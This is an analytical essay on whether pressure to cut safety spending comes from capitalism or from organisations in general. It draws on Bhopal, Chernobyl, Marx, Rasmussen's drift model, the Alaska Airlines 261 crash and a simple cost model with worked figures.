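# Profit, scarcity and safety: is cost-cutting pressure a product of capitalism or of organisations in general?

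## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations that run dangerous operations have to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents, and many spend too little. Writers on industrial accidents disagree about why. Some blame capitalism, because firms in competitive markets must cut costs or go out of business. Others think that any organisation short of money and time feels the same pressure, whether it is a firm, a ministry or a space agency. Still others blame legal and financial rules that let the people who decide on safety escape most of the cost of an accident. The answer matters for policy because nationalising an industry does little good if the problem is its deadlines or compensation law.

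Two disasters of the 1980s seem to support opposite answers to this question. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked more than 40 tons of the highly toxic chemical methyl isocyanate. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800. Profits had fallen, local managers had orders to prepare the plant for sale, and the equipment for cooling, neutralising and burning off the gas was out of service.

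On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, a state enterprise with no shareholders. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that the rods meant to shut such reactors down had a dangerous flaw, and had not corrected it. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that Soviet regulation had been too weak "to counter pressures for production".

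Bhopal and Chernobyl cannot show whether the pursuit of profit makes plants less safe, though Bhopal looks like evidence that it does and Chernobyl like evidence that profit matters little. Both are famous because they went wrong, and we cannot learn from either how often comparable plants under the same kind of owner ran safely.

### Terms

A *safety shortfall* exists when an organisation spends less money, time or attention on safety than the expected harm to everyone affected would justify. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it occurs, and the people affected include neighbours who have no dealings with the organisation. Accidents are an unreliable sign of a shortfall, because some risk remains even when spending is at the right level, and an organisation with a large shortfall may run for years without an accident.

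*Cost minimisation* means producing a given output with the least spending. *Output pressure* is pressure to produce more or sooner, and it can be strong even where nobody watches costs. The two disasters illustrate the difference. According to Broughton, the Bhopal plant ran at a quarter of its capacity in 1984 because demand for pesticides had fallen. The company did not need more output and was trying to reduce its losses. In the Soviet case, the advisory group wrote of production goals and called the pressure to meet them "inevitable".

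*Market dependence* means that producers must sell competitively to survive. It usually comes with a *hard budget constraint*, under which an organisation that overspends fails. Under a *soft budget constraint*, someone else, usually the state, covers the losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the distinction. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, argues that the more likely a rescue seems to an organisation, the softer its constraint. Kornai (2014), in a later study with the same title, adds that a constraint becomes soft once people come to count on rescue, and that a single bailout is not enough. He finds soft constraints in both capitalist and socialist economies, so "hard" and "soft" do not mean the same as "private" and "public".

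*Slack* is spare money, staff or time beyond what current output needs. The Bhopal plant had idle production capacity but very little of the slack that protects people. Its staff had drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit on the methyl isocyanate tank for use elsewhere on the site.

*Drift* is the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation, through steps that each look reasonable. The idea matters because safety can fall short without anyone choosing that outcome. If a manager keeps postponing repairs in a plant with several layers of protection, the plant can end up running without protection, even though nobody decided to run it that way.

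### Ownership, competition and reward

The phrase "the profit motive" conflates who owns an organisation, whether it faces competition, and what it is rewarded for, which can vary separately. A private monopoly has profit-seeking owners but no competitors, and a state airline may have to compete for passengers. A factory in a planned economy has neither private owners nor competitors, but its director may still receive a bonus for beating an output target. Vickers and Yarrow, two economists who studied the British privatisations of 1979 to 1987, therefore analyse ownership, competition and regulation as distinct influences on how public and private firms perform.

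Ownership often affects behaviour through incentives. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* models a provider of a public service who can invest in cutting costs or in raising quality, under a contract that cannot specify everything the public cares about. A private contractor has a stronger incentive to do both than a government employee. His incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, because he ignores the damage to any quality that the contract leaves out. The paper applies the model to prisons, but it also fits safety well, because a contract can require a refrigeration unit much more easily than it can require vigilance. The result is not a general case against private ownership, since the contractor also has more reason to find improvements, and the case against using him weakens as the contract covers more of what matters.

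Bhopal was less purely private than its reputation suggests. The American parent held about 51 per cent of the Indian subsidiary, and in Broughton's account the Indian government held 22 per cent. Local officials knew of safety problems at the plant but, even though the local government had no claim on the profits, they hesitated to impose heavy costs on a struggling company that employed so many people.

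Competition had earlier helped to bring a more hazardous process to Bhopal. Shrivastava's *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* describes a declining pesticide market in which more than 300 small manufacturers competed with the subsidiary. To cut costs, the company decided to make key ingredients itself instead of buying them, and in 1981 it opened the unit that produced methyl isocyanate. Cutbacks followed between 1981 and 1984, as poor finances weakened the protection around the process. But competition did not dictate every detail of the company's choice. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies, which also had to make a profit, would not store methyl isocyanate in large tanks.

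### A small model of safety spending

It is hard to infer the cause of a shortfall from the shortfall itself, as a little algebra shows. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the usual economic model. Someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability, *p(x)*, of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best when *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. If the person who chooses *x* must pay for all the harm, his own costs are the same sum, so he chooses the level of care that is best for society.

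Two additions make the model useful for the present question. The *share of the loss borne*, *b*, is the fraction of an accident's total harm that falls on those who decide how much to spend on safety. The *weight on resources*, *m*, is how much those people value a unit of money or time saved. It rises with tight budgets, deadlines and rivalry. A manager then chooses safety spending *s* to minimise

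m·s + b·p(s)·L

where *L* is the total harm and the chance of an accident is

p(s) = p0·exp(−s/k).

Here *p0* is the chance of an accident with no safety spending, and *k* measures how slowly spending reduces it. Every additional *k* units of spending cut the remaining chance by about 63 per cent. One more unit of spending costs the manager *m* and saves him (b·p0·L/k)·exp(−s/k) in expected loss. He stops where the two are equal, which gives

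s* = k·ln(b·p0·L/(m·k)),

or zero if that is negative.

The numbers below are invented for illustration: p0 = 0.1, L = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Case | b | m | Spending s* | Chance of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker bears all the harm, ordinary weight on resources | 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0% | 10.0 |
| Firm that bears 30% of the loss | 0.3 | 1 | 11.0 | 3.3% | 33.3 |
| Ministry that bears all of it but values resources threefold | 1 | 3 | 12.0 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
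| Organisation with both problems | 0.3 | 3 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 100.0 |

The firm and the ministry spend almost the same on safety, about half of what the full harm would justify, and they run about three times the risk. The firm spends too little because it passes its losses to other people, and the ministry because it is desperate for resources. An inspector who saw only the two safety budgets could not tell which was which. *b* and *m* enter the formula only as the ratio b/m, so a ministry with m = 3.33 would match the firm exactly. The remedies still differ, because full liability would raise the firm's spending to 23.0 and leave the ministry's unchanged. Either problem alone cuts spending by about half, and the last row shows that together they cut it to zero.

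Ignorance alone can produce the same figure. A manager who bears the whole loss and feels no special scarcity, but believes that *p0* is 0.03 when it is really 0.1, also spends 11.0. Ignorance may also have limited safety spending at Bhopal, where Shrivastava lists top management's ignorance of the hazards among the failures inside the plant, along with cost-cutting and a lack of investment in safety.

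The benchmark of 23.0 also depends on the judgement that a unit of money is worth one unit to society. In a very poor country, the same money might do far more good in a hospital or a water supply. A weight of 3 could then be correct, and spending of 12.0 would not be a shortfall, so comparisons between rich and poor countries need care.

Real values of *b* are hard to pin down. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal claims for $470 million. Broughton reports that if it had paid victims at the rate American courts were awarding to people with asbestosis, the bill would have exceeded the $10 billion that the company was worth and insured for. By that measure, the settlement covered less than 5 per cent of the harm. Shrivastava estimates that the victims were asking for $600 million to $1.2 billion in 1985, with deaths valued at the Indian standards of the time. By that measure, it covered between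 39 and 78 per cent. The share depends heavily on how one values an Indian life. Investors took the settlement as good news, and the company's shares rose 7 per cent. In 1988 the company reported record earnings of $4.88 a share, after a charge of $0.43 a share for the Bhopal litigation.

Union Carbide lost more than the settlement, since its share price fell after the disaster and it had to sell its most profitable division to fight off a hostile takeover. Moreover, the relevant loss for *b* is the one managers expected before the accident, which cannot be inferred from any settlement.

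The same condition can change both *b* and *m*. A firm near bankruptcy puts a high value on every unit of cash. It also has few assets to lose, so it bears little of any harm that exceeds them, which Shavell discusses as the judgment-proof problem. A soft budget constraint can have opposing effects on safety. Rescue makes money less scarce, which favours safety, but if the state also pays for accidents, managers have less to fear from them.

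We therefore need comparisons in which only one thing changes. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the same pesticide as its Bhopal plant, but safety equipment and procedures at Bhopal were far below the Institute standard. Since both plants had the same parent company, private ownership alone cannot explain the gap. But the Indian plant was losing money, which raises *m*, and its victims had less prospect of large damages, which lowers *b*. The comparison leaves both explanations open. A better comparison can come from a *quasi-experiment*, a study that uses a real-world change, such as a sale of plants, to compare those affected with similar ones that were not.

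### Three positions and how to test them

The first position is that capitalism creates the pressure. Producers who depend on the market have to keep cutting costs, an argument with roots in Karl Marx, and safety is one of the costs they cut. The position is supported if safety worsens when producers come to depend on competitive sales, with technology and law unchanged, and improves when something shelters them from competition. Equally large safety shortfalls where nobody has to sell to survive would count against it. One clear Soviet case is enough to refute the strong claim that only capitalism produces shortfalls. The milder claim, that capitalism makes them larger or more common, can be tested only with accident rates across many workplaces.

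The opposing view is that every organisation feels the pressure, because money, time and attention are always limited and daily work drifts towards whatever saves them. The best-known version comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Since every organisation is short of something, this view risks being impossible to disprove. To be testable, it has to predict that safety worsens as budgets and deadlines tighten, whoever owns the organisation. Evidence that safety in public agencies declines when money runs short and recovers when they regain slack would support it. The view would be weakened if private and public organisations under equally tight budgets and deadlines differed consistently in safety, or if well-funded organisations with no urgent deadlines had safety shortfalls as large as those under pressure.

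The remaining position is that decision-makers spend too little on safety because much of the harm from accidents falls on others. A good test is a case where *b* changes while ownership and competition stay the same. American workers' compensation laws, most of which date from the 1910s, come close. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay on the history of factory safety, recounts how the laws raised an employer's cost for a fatal accident from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. Companies remained private and kept competing, but they set up safety departments in response, and injury rates in many industries fell dramatically over the following decades. The test is imperfect because some large companies, such as US Steel and DuPont, had started safety programmes before the laws came in, and the essay points to their exposure to bad publicity and their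 greater resources. Stronger evidence against the position would come from organisations whose decision-makers stand to bear nearly all the harm of an accident, know the risk, and still spend too little.

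## The case that capitalism creates the pressure

### Marx on competition and safety

The best-known form of the argument is in Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867), which follows the struggle over the British Factory Acts. These laws limited the working day in textile mills, first for children and later for women. Marx believed that long hours wore workers out and killed them early, and he called capital "reckless of the health or length of life of the labourer" unless society compels it to behave otherwise. He blamed competition rather than bad character, writing that free competition brings "external coercive laws" to bear on every capitalist, whatever his intentions. If a rival works his employees longer and sells more cheaply, a considerate mill owner must do the same or lose business. Some owners who had obeyed the Factory Act of 1833 complained to Parliament that competitors who broke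 it had an unfair advantage.

Marx's argument also depends on competition among workers. When the factory inspector Leonard Horner questioned men who worked more than ten hours, most told him that they would rather work ten for lower wages, but that others would take their places at once if they refused the longer hours. Marx thought this constant surplus of labour explained why employers could wear people out and replace them. He compared them to slave-owners, who lost capital when a slave died and so had some reason to take care, but who worked slaves to death anyway when they could easily buy replacements. Employers could similarly replace their workers with people from Ireland and the English countryside.

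In *Capital Vol. III Part I*, which Friedrich Engels published after Marx's death, Marx turns from working hours to buildings and equipment. He divides a capitalist's outlay into wages, *v*, and constant capital, *c*, which covers buildings, machines and materials. Workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and he calls the excess surplus value, *s*. The rate of profit is s/(c + v). Suppose wages are 20, surplus value is 20 and constant capital is 80. The rate of profit is then 20 per cent. If the owner can get the same work done with constant capital of 60, the rate rises to 25 per cent. Ventilation, machine guards and floor space all belong to *c*, so leaving them out raises the rate of profit as long as output does not suffer.

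Coal mining was one of Marx's main examples. He quotes an official report that blamed "double competition" for the state of the pits. Mine owners competing with one another spent only enough to overcome the most obvious physical difficulties. Colliers, who usually outnumbered the jobs, accepted great danger for slightly more than a farm labourer's wage. Many owners sank only one shaft, which left miners with poor ventilation and no way out if the shaft became blocked. According to a second report, accidents killed 8,466 people in English collieries between 1852 and 1861, though its writers admitted that the figure was far too low. Competition among owners raises the weight on resources, *m*, while competition among workers lowers the share of the loss that the owner bears, *b*, because men who accept danger for little extra pay charge the owner little for imposing it.

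Marx's most vivid example fits his theory less well. Parliament required guards on factory machinery in 1844, but manufacturers ignored the law for ten years. When the government announced that it would enforce the law, they formed an association in Manchester to resist and raised more than £50,000 by charging members two shillings per horsepower. An inspector in Scotland described a Glasgow firm that used scrap iron to make guards for all its machines for £9 1s. Joining the association would have cost the firm £11. An owner who cared only about costs would have fitted the guards, at least where they were this cheap. Competition between British mills does not explain the resistance either, since the law applied to all of them. The manufacturers may have been defending something else, such as their freedom to run their factories without inspectors.

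American employers in the early twentieth century behaved more as the competition argument predicts. *Accidents Will Happen*, the Boston Fed's short history of workplace safety, reports that they resisted safety rules less than one might have expected, perhaps because a rule that binds every firm puts none at a disadvantage.

### Before market dependence

Marx described an economy that was already capitalist. To claim that capitalism *creates* the pressure, one must also show that people were free of it before capitalism. The historians Robert Brenner and Ellen Meiksins Wood have tried to show this.

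*The Low Countries in the Transition to Capitalism* (Brenner, 2001) begins with medieval peasants who had enough land and tools to feed themselves. They often sold produce but did not have to sell it to survive. A peasant who specialised in flax might have earned more in a normal year, but he could starve in a famine, when grain prices soared and people stopped buying everything else. Peasants therefore grew a mixture of what they needed and sold what was left over. Brenner calls this rule "safety first", meaning safety from hunger. They also had many children and divided their land among their sons, which made farms less efficient. They could do this because nobody who farmed more cheaply could take their land.

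Their lords had little reason to cut costs either. Most lords could feed their households from their own estates and took whatever else they wanted from the peasants by force. Investing in better tools for the estate was unprofitable, because peasants with their own plots did not fear dismissal and had little reason to use the tools well. A lord who wanted more income gained more by farming new land or spending the money on soldiers.

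According to Wood, in *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism*, English landlords owned unusually large estates but had less coercive power than lords on the Continent. They let their land to tenants, increasingly at rents that followed the market. From the sixteenth century a growing number of tenants had to compete for leases, and an inefficient one could lose his farm to someone who could pay more. Even farmers who owned their land had to match the prices of more productive neighbours, and some failed.

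Brenner and Wood attribute the pressure to this dependence rather than to trade or the wish to be rich, both of which are much older than capitalism. Their argument does not require wage labour either, since a family that farms without hired hands feels the pressure as soon as it must buy or rent what it needs to live. Brenner writes that such producers have to maximise what they earn from exchange "on pain of extinction". He argues that cost-cutting becomes continuous and spreads through a whole economy only when producers are in this position.

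Neither Brenner nor Wood counts accidents, so their histories bear on safety only if safety is among the costs that producers cut. The closest parallel to safety rules in Wood's account is the village customs that restricted how peasants used land, in order to preserve the community, help its poorer members and perhaps conserve the soil. Landlords who wanted higher returns got rid of these restrictions. But the change also made farming more productive, and a country that grows more food per worker is better protected against hunger, the danger Brenner's peasants feared most. The history is much stronger evidence that market dependence creates pressure to cut costs than that it made life more dangerous overall.

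Parts of the history are also in dispute. The P2P Foundation's *Agrarian Class Structures and the Origins of Capitalism*, a second-hand summary, says that later research found no simple competitive dynamic between English landlords and tenants. Military rivalry between lords raises a more damaging objection for the present question. Brenner calls this rivalry the "analogue" of competition between capitalist firms, since a lord who fell behind in arms could lose everything. Duchesne (2016), in *Robert Brenner on Political Accumulation and the Transition to Capitalism*, argues that it undermines Brenner's claim that the balance of power between lords and peasants determined Europe's long-run development. It also means that rivals can eliminate organisations even where nobody depends on a market. The lords responded by building up armies instead of making production cheaper, but a state arming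 in a hurry may press its workers as hard as a capitalist firm does.

### From profit to injury

The political scientist Charles Noble sets out the steps from profit to injury that the historians do not explain. His *Liberalism at Work* is a history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency for workplace safety. He assumes that firms maximise profit, because even managers with other goals need profit to pursue them. Profit-seeking then leads employers to try to get as much work as possible out of their employees, which requires control over how people work, and to try to produce at the lowest cost.

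Employers' drive to get more work out of their workers raises hazards directly. When an employer speeds up production, or puts fewer people on a task without reducing the quota, workers hurry, make more mistakes and are more likely to get caught in machinery. Noble observes that two workers may do a job more efficiently than three, but that three will probably do it more safely. A manager looking for savings will regard the third worker as redundant, although the spare capacity that worker provides protects the other two.

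Cost-cutting also affects the choice of equipment. Engineering controls, which change the production process, generally protect people better than masks and ear plugs, but they cost much more, so employers prefer the masks and ear plugs. OSHA estimated that changing machinery and plants to lower the permitted noise level from 90 to 85 decibels could cost American industry $18.5 billion initially and $1.1 billion a year afterwards. Noble warns that opponents of regulation have used exaggerated estimates, but he does not doubt that protection is expensive. Training is vulnerable too, because it costs money and takes people away from their work. Managers also hesitate to stop a dangerous process unless it threatens the plant as well as the workers, as a refinery explosion does. Firms that want to lower costs or win new markets adopt new materials and processes before anyone fully understands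 the hazards.

Worker participation also suffers, though less obviously. Noble cites research showing that workplaces are safer when workers help run safety programmes, because they know the hazards first-hand and cooperate more readily. But participation also gives workers some independence and brings them together, which makes it easier for them to resist management. Employers who want to keep control therefore split work into narrow jobs, move people between them and leave them little time to form groups. As relations deteriorate, workers keep quiet about dangers for fear of reprisals and dismiss safety lessons as company propaganda, while managers see complaints as a challenge to their authority. The wish for control may also explain why the Manchester manufacturers were prepared to pay more to fight machine guards than some guards would have cost.

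Noble recognises that employers have financial reasons to prevent accidents and would all benefit from a healthy workforce. But each firm decides for itself what prevention is worth. Business leaders who called for reforms struggled to impose them on their competitors, which is again Marx's point about the individual capitalist.

Noble's argument is mostly deduction. He shows how profit-seeking could lead to injuries but measures few of the steps, and his own figures suggest that other influences are large. In 1980 American construction firms had 15.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.0 in finance and real estate. Both groups were seeking profit, so most of the difference must come from the nature of the work. Employers in the same line of business also differ on safety, partly because some face strong unions. The United Auto Workers, for example, had some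 success in forcing employers to reduce noise.

Noble does not think hazards are unique to capitalism either. He points out that Soviet plastics workers were exposed to polyvinyl chloride, and that Chinese workers under Mao Zedong learned that strict observance of safety measures was "bourgeois" and "cowardly". He claims that capitalist firms "create and distribute occupational hazards in similar ways". Under capitalism, the scattered decisions of investors and managers, and to a lesser extent workers' choices between jobs, determine who runs which risks. In a state socialist economy, officials determine this when they set investment plans, production schedules and work rules. Noble's claim would hold even if both systems injured the same number of people, because it is about how hazards arise.

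### What researchers saw at work

If the theory is right, people who get hurt at work should often have been under pressure to produce. In *Safety or profit*, two British sociologists, Nichols and Armstrong (1973), studied the causes of accidents in a large firm. They were answering the Robens Report, an official inquiry that blamed accidents on apathy and argued that too much safety law had led people to leave safety to outsiders and become careless. Nichols and Armstrong chose a firm where apathy was an unlikely explanation, with progressive managers, a well-developed safety organisation and workers who took safety seriously. The firm still had many accidents, and they described five typical ones in the workers' own words. Housden (1974), in a sympathetic review also titled *Safety or Profit*, reports that constant pressure for production lay behind all five. The law did little to counter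 this pressure, as fewer than one accident in a hundred led to a prosecution and the average fine was about £40.

This is good evidence against the apathy theory, at least in that firm, but weaker evidence about capitalism. Five accidents cannot show how often people worked under the same pressure without getting hurt, and the study did not compare the firm with an enterprise that did not need to make a profit. The pressure Housden describes is also pressure for output, which a ministry with a production target could exert just as well. He says that a capitalist economy "necessarily imposes" it on enterprises, but the accidents do not establish where it came from.

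W. G. Carson studied the whole North Sea oil industry, where work was very dangerous in the early years of drilling. The University of Glasgow's *Working offshore* cites a British Medical Association report on the first nine months of 1975, which found that oil workers were ten times as likely to die as coal miners and more than twice as likely as fishermen, the next most endangered group. About one diver in a hundred died. The report blamed both the harsh environment and the pressure on workers to produce quickly.

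Carson's *Other price of Britain's oil* appeared in the early 1980s, when just over 100 people had died in the British offshore industry. It reviews the accident statistics and examines how the government made and enforced safety law. Carson drew attention to ordinary, avoidable causes, such as poor communication, shortcuts under pressure and missing basic precautions, rather than to the sea or the unfamiliar technology. He also saw a parallel with Britain's early factories. Defenders of both industries argued that strict enforcement would damage the economy, and that only people who understood the technology should supervise the work.

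The British government did little to restrain the companies. It wanted the country to become self-sufficient in oil quickly, and the department responsible for energy supply also had the decisive say over offshore safety. It put production first and was very reluctant to prosecute.

In the North Sea case, the government may have been serving private industry, as those who blame capitalism argue, or it may have hurried because it was short of fuel, which would have been a reason to hurry whoever owned the rigs. *The Political Economy of Workplace Injury in Canada* makes the first argument about Canadian governments, which it says choose ineffective regulation because they put profitability first. Carson's evidence shows officials and companies pushing in the same direction, so it cannot tell us whether a state oil company would have gone more slowly. Britain's coal mines were publicly owned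 in 1975 and much safer than the rigs, but that comparison does not settle the matter either, because miners did not have to dive in the North Sea.

### Necessary, sufficient or only stronger?

Chernobyl shows that safety shortfalls can arise without capitalism, and some fierce critics of capitalism accept this. In *Accidental costs*, an article in a socialist magazine, Skelton (1979) blames a system that puts profits before people, but adds that state-owned enterprises ignore safety rules as blithely as private businessmen do. Some socialists reply that the Soviet Union was itself a form of capitalism run by the state, but this abandons the link with competitive markets on which Brenner and Wood rely. Brenner's narrower claim, that perhaps only market dependence makes cost-cutting continuous across an entire economy, is easier to defend.

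Marx's own figures suggest that capitalism alone is not enough to create the pressure to cut costs on safety. British factories under inspection had 29 per cent fewer accidents in 1858 and 1859 than in 1845 and 1846, although they employed 20 per cent more people. Accidents per worker therefore fell by about 41 per cent, while Britain became no less capitalist. Marx gave most of the credit to new machines that came with safety devices fitted, at no extra cost to the mill owner. He also mentioned a few injured workers who had won heavy damages. In the mines, accidents decreased markedly after inspection began. Marx took this as proof of how capitalists behave without inspection, but it is equally good evidence that a capitalist country can make them behave differently.

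The effect of competition on safety depends on what an accident costs the firm. The table applies the model from the previous section to two competing firms that are identical (*m* = 1) except that one spends 11.0 on safety and the other spends the socially best 23.0. For each firm, it shows safety spending plus the firm's share of the expected harm.

| Share of the loss borne (b) | Total cost of the firm that spends 11.0 | Total cost of the firm that spends 23.0 |
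|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 44.3 | 33.0 |

When firms bear only 30 per cent of the harm, the careful firm's costs are 5.0 higher than the careless firm's. A monopolist that chose to be careful could pay the difference out of its profits, but in a competitive market with margins below 5.0 the careful firm fails. When firms bear all of the harm, the careless firm has the higher costs and is at a disadvantage. The model supports Marx's claim that good intentions will not survive competition, but it also shows that whether competition favours carelessness or care depends on law and compensation.

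Rare disasters complicate this and help the anti-capitalist case. If the model's accident probability is annual, the careless firm has a 3.3 per cent chance of an accident each year and about a 71 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Until an accident happens, its costs are lower, even if the law would make it pay in full for a disaster. It can therefore undercut the careful firm and drive it out of business first. Competition thus protects safety poorly where accidents are rare and very large, as at Bhopal, and better where they are small and frequent enough to show up in each year's accounts.

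The most defensible version of the argument is that capitalism makes the pressure harder to escape. In a ministry or a state factory, someone can extend a deadline or lower a target, even if they seldom do. No one in a competitive market can excuse a firm from matching its rivals' prices. The mill owners who obeyed the Factory Act had to turn to Parliament for help, which could bind all their British competitors but not foreign ones.

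Worker-owned firms would make a good test because the people who decide on safety are also the people who get hurt, but the firm still has to compete. Wood writes that workers who own their firms will have to "exploit themselves" as long as they depend on the market. Marx thought the situation was "quite different" in worker-owned factories, such as those in Rochdale in northern England, though he was writing about the workers' attitude to thrift, not about accidents. If worker-owned firms were as dangerous as their private competitors, Wood would have strong evidence that competition is to blame, while a much better safety record would suggest that it matters more who decides and who gets hurt.

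## The case that every organisation feels the pressure

A worker-owned firm, a ministry and a private refinery all run short of money, time and energy. Some safety researchers think people in any of them will keep making small savings until the organisation has used up its margin of safety.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how this happens. Rasmussen began by designing control systems for hazardous plants, but accident records led him to study the operators, then the people who planned their work, and finally managers and lawmakers. He came to think that lists of human errors explain little, because in practice nobody follows written rules to the letter, and civil servants can even stage a strike by following them exactly.

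Rasmussen pictures an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within a space with three boundaries. One marks economic failure, where the organisation can no longer cover its costs. Another marks an unacceptable workload, which staff cannot or will not carry. The third marks the limit of safe performance, and an organisation that crosses it may have an accident.

The point moves because instructions always leave people some freedom in how they do a job. They try out variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures give this motion a direction. Managers push towards efficiency, away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do each task, moving away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move the organisation towards the limit of safe performance, though nobody intends an accident. Safety campaigns counter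 these pressures only while they last. Wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. Drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes, for example, changed how they drove and offset the benefit.

Rasmussen argues that the usual way of protecting hazardous plants keeps people from noticing danger as they approach it. Engineers install several independent barriers so that no single failure can cause a disaster. When someone lets one barrier lapse, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. Whether one department can safely relax its precautions also depends on what other departments have done, which its staff usually cannot see.

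An example with invented numbers shows how much risk the barriers can hide. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous disturbances a year and three barriers, each of which fails to stop one disturbance in a hundred. An accident requires all three to fail, so the plant can expect one every 100,000 years. With one barrier out of service, it can expect one every 1,000 years, and with two out, one every ten years. The risk is then 10,000 times higher, yet the plant still has a 60 per cent chance of running for five years without an accident.

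Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's stability, the berths, the freight, the number of passengers and the timetable. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen believes that in such cases preventing the final mistake only postpones the accident, because some other ordinary variation will set it off later.

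A later computer simulation of the model used system dynamics, a method for studying how pressures and responses feed back on one another. In a variety of scenarios, pressure to improve performance made the simulated organisation's boundary of acceptable performance drift, and the organisation could end up working so close to the margin that catastrophic failure became very likely. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, since pressure and adaptation are enough to produce drift. Because the modellers supplied the pressure, the simulation cannot show where it comes from in real organisations.

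### A screw that needed grease

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker traces drift through the maintenance of a real aircraft. In January 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism's load-bearing thread wears away without enough grease. When the manufacturer launched the original version of the aircraft in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the interval then grew in stages.

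| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Increase on the previous interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 | – |
| 1985 | 700 | 133% |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% |

The scheduled interval between greasings eventually grew to more than eight times its original length. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines had developed the maintenance standards, and each extension made sense to the people who agreed to it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had greased the screw adequately at the last scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

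Dekker writes that no system, regulators included, is immune to "the pressures of scarcity and competition". The dispute over capitalism requires separating these two pressures, and Alaska Airlines faced both. His point about feedback is more useful. An airline that greases a screw less often immediately saves time and money, and can measure the saving. Nobody can see how much less safe the airline has become, and every uneventful flight seems to confirm that the decision was sound. The same is true of a ministry that postpones an inspection.

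Feedback this poor can leave a manager unaware of the hazard, which is enough to cause a shortfall even if he would pay for the accident himself. In the earlier example of two competing firms, the careless firm had about a 71 per cent chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, and the careful firm had a 90 per cent chance. A manager who has gone ten years without an accident can therefore tell very little about which kind of plant he is running.

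### How much of the pressure is competition?

One of Rasmussen's two pressures is more general than the other. Workers anywhere may look for an easier way to do a job, but he repeatedly links the pressure to cut costs to the markets of his own time. He writes that companies live in a "very aggressive and competitive environment", which makes their managers focus on short-term finances and survival at the expense of welfare and safety. He contrasts this with more stable conditions in the past.

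His shipping examples fit the case against capitalism well. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition neutralised the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners. After a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official warned on television that safety might decline because banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, were increasingly running ships.

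Rasmussen then applies the same explanation to Chernobyl. He lists it with Bhopal, Zeebrugge and the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, as accidents that followed from pressure for cost-effectiveness in an "aggressive, competitive environment". That does not describe a Soviet power station, which had no competitors, and the IAEA's advisory group wrote of pressure for production, not pressure to save money. But if Chernobyl did migrate towards an accident in the way Rasmussen describes, it supports the general view, because it shows that an organisation can do so without competition.

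Rasmussen's model therefore partly supports both sides. The boundary of economic failure works much like a hard budget constraint. A firm in a competitive market is always close to it, and rivals who lower their prices bring it closer. For an organisation that can count on a rescue, the boundary is further away and managers have less reason to fear it. But its staff still prefer an easier day, and it may have output targets to meet. Such an organisation would probably drift more slowly, or drift more through skipped checks than through budget cuts. Rasmussen did not measure the two pressures separately, so his model does not show how much drift would remain without competition.

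### Hollnagel's trade-off

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues more generally in *The ETTO Principle* (2013) that people and organisations almost always have to trade efficiency against thoroughness. Time spent preparing a task is not available for doing it, so nobody can maximise both. Prioritising output makes people less thorough, and prioritising safety makes them less efficient. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, repeats his comparison with a wild bird, which has no employer or market but must still lower its head to find food and raise it to watch for predators.

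One of Hollnagel's examples comes from a 1931 safety manual. A man operating a circular saw lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, without getting hurt. Using the stick took extra movements for every board. It is unclear from the story whether he was paid per board, which would also have given him a financial reason to hurry.

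German air traffic control is a better test, because the company that runs it is state-owned and has no rival in its airspace. Hollnagel timed a message to aircraft approaching Frankfurt. The official wording took about 4.7 seconds, and a shortened version took 3.0. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 messages for each, saving even one second per message frees more than 11 minutes an hour. Controllers have a reason to take this shortcut simply because aircraft keep arriving. Public bodies can demand savings too. The European Union's programme to modernise air traffic control aimed to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer and halve the cost of the service. Critics of capitalism can reply that airlines, which do compete, stood to gain from the extra capacity and lower costs.

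Rasmussen's push towards less effort can work against cost minimisation. *Efficiency over thoroughness in laboratory testing decision making in primary care*, a research review, describes doctors with heavy workloads and little time who often regard laboratory tests as trivial. A doctor who orders a test to end a consultation saves a few minutes but adds to the health service's bill.

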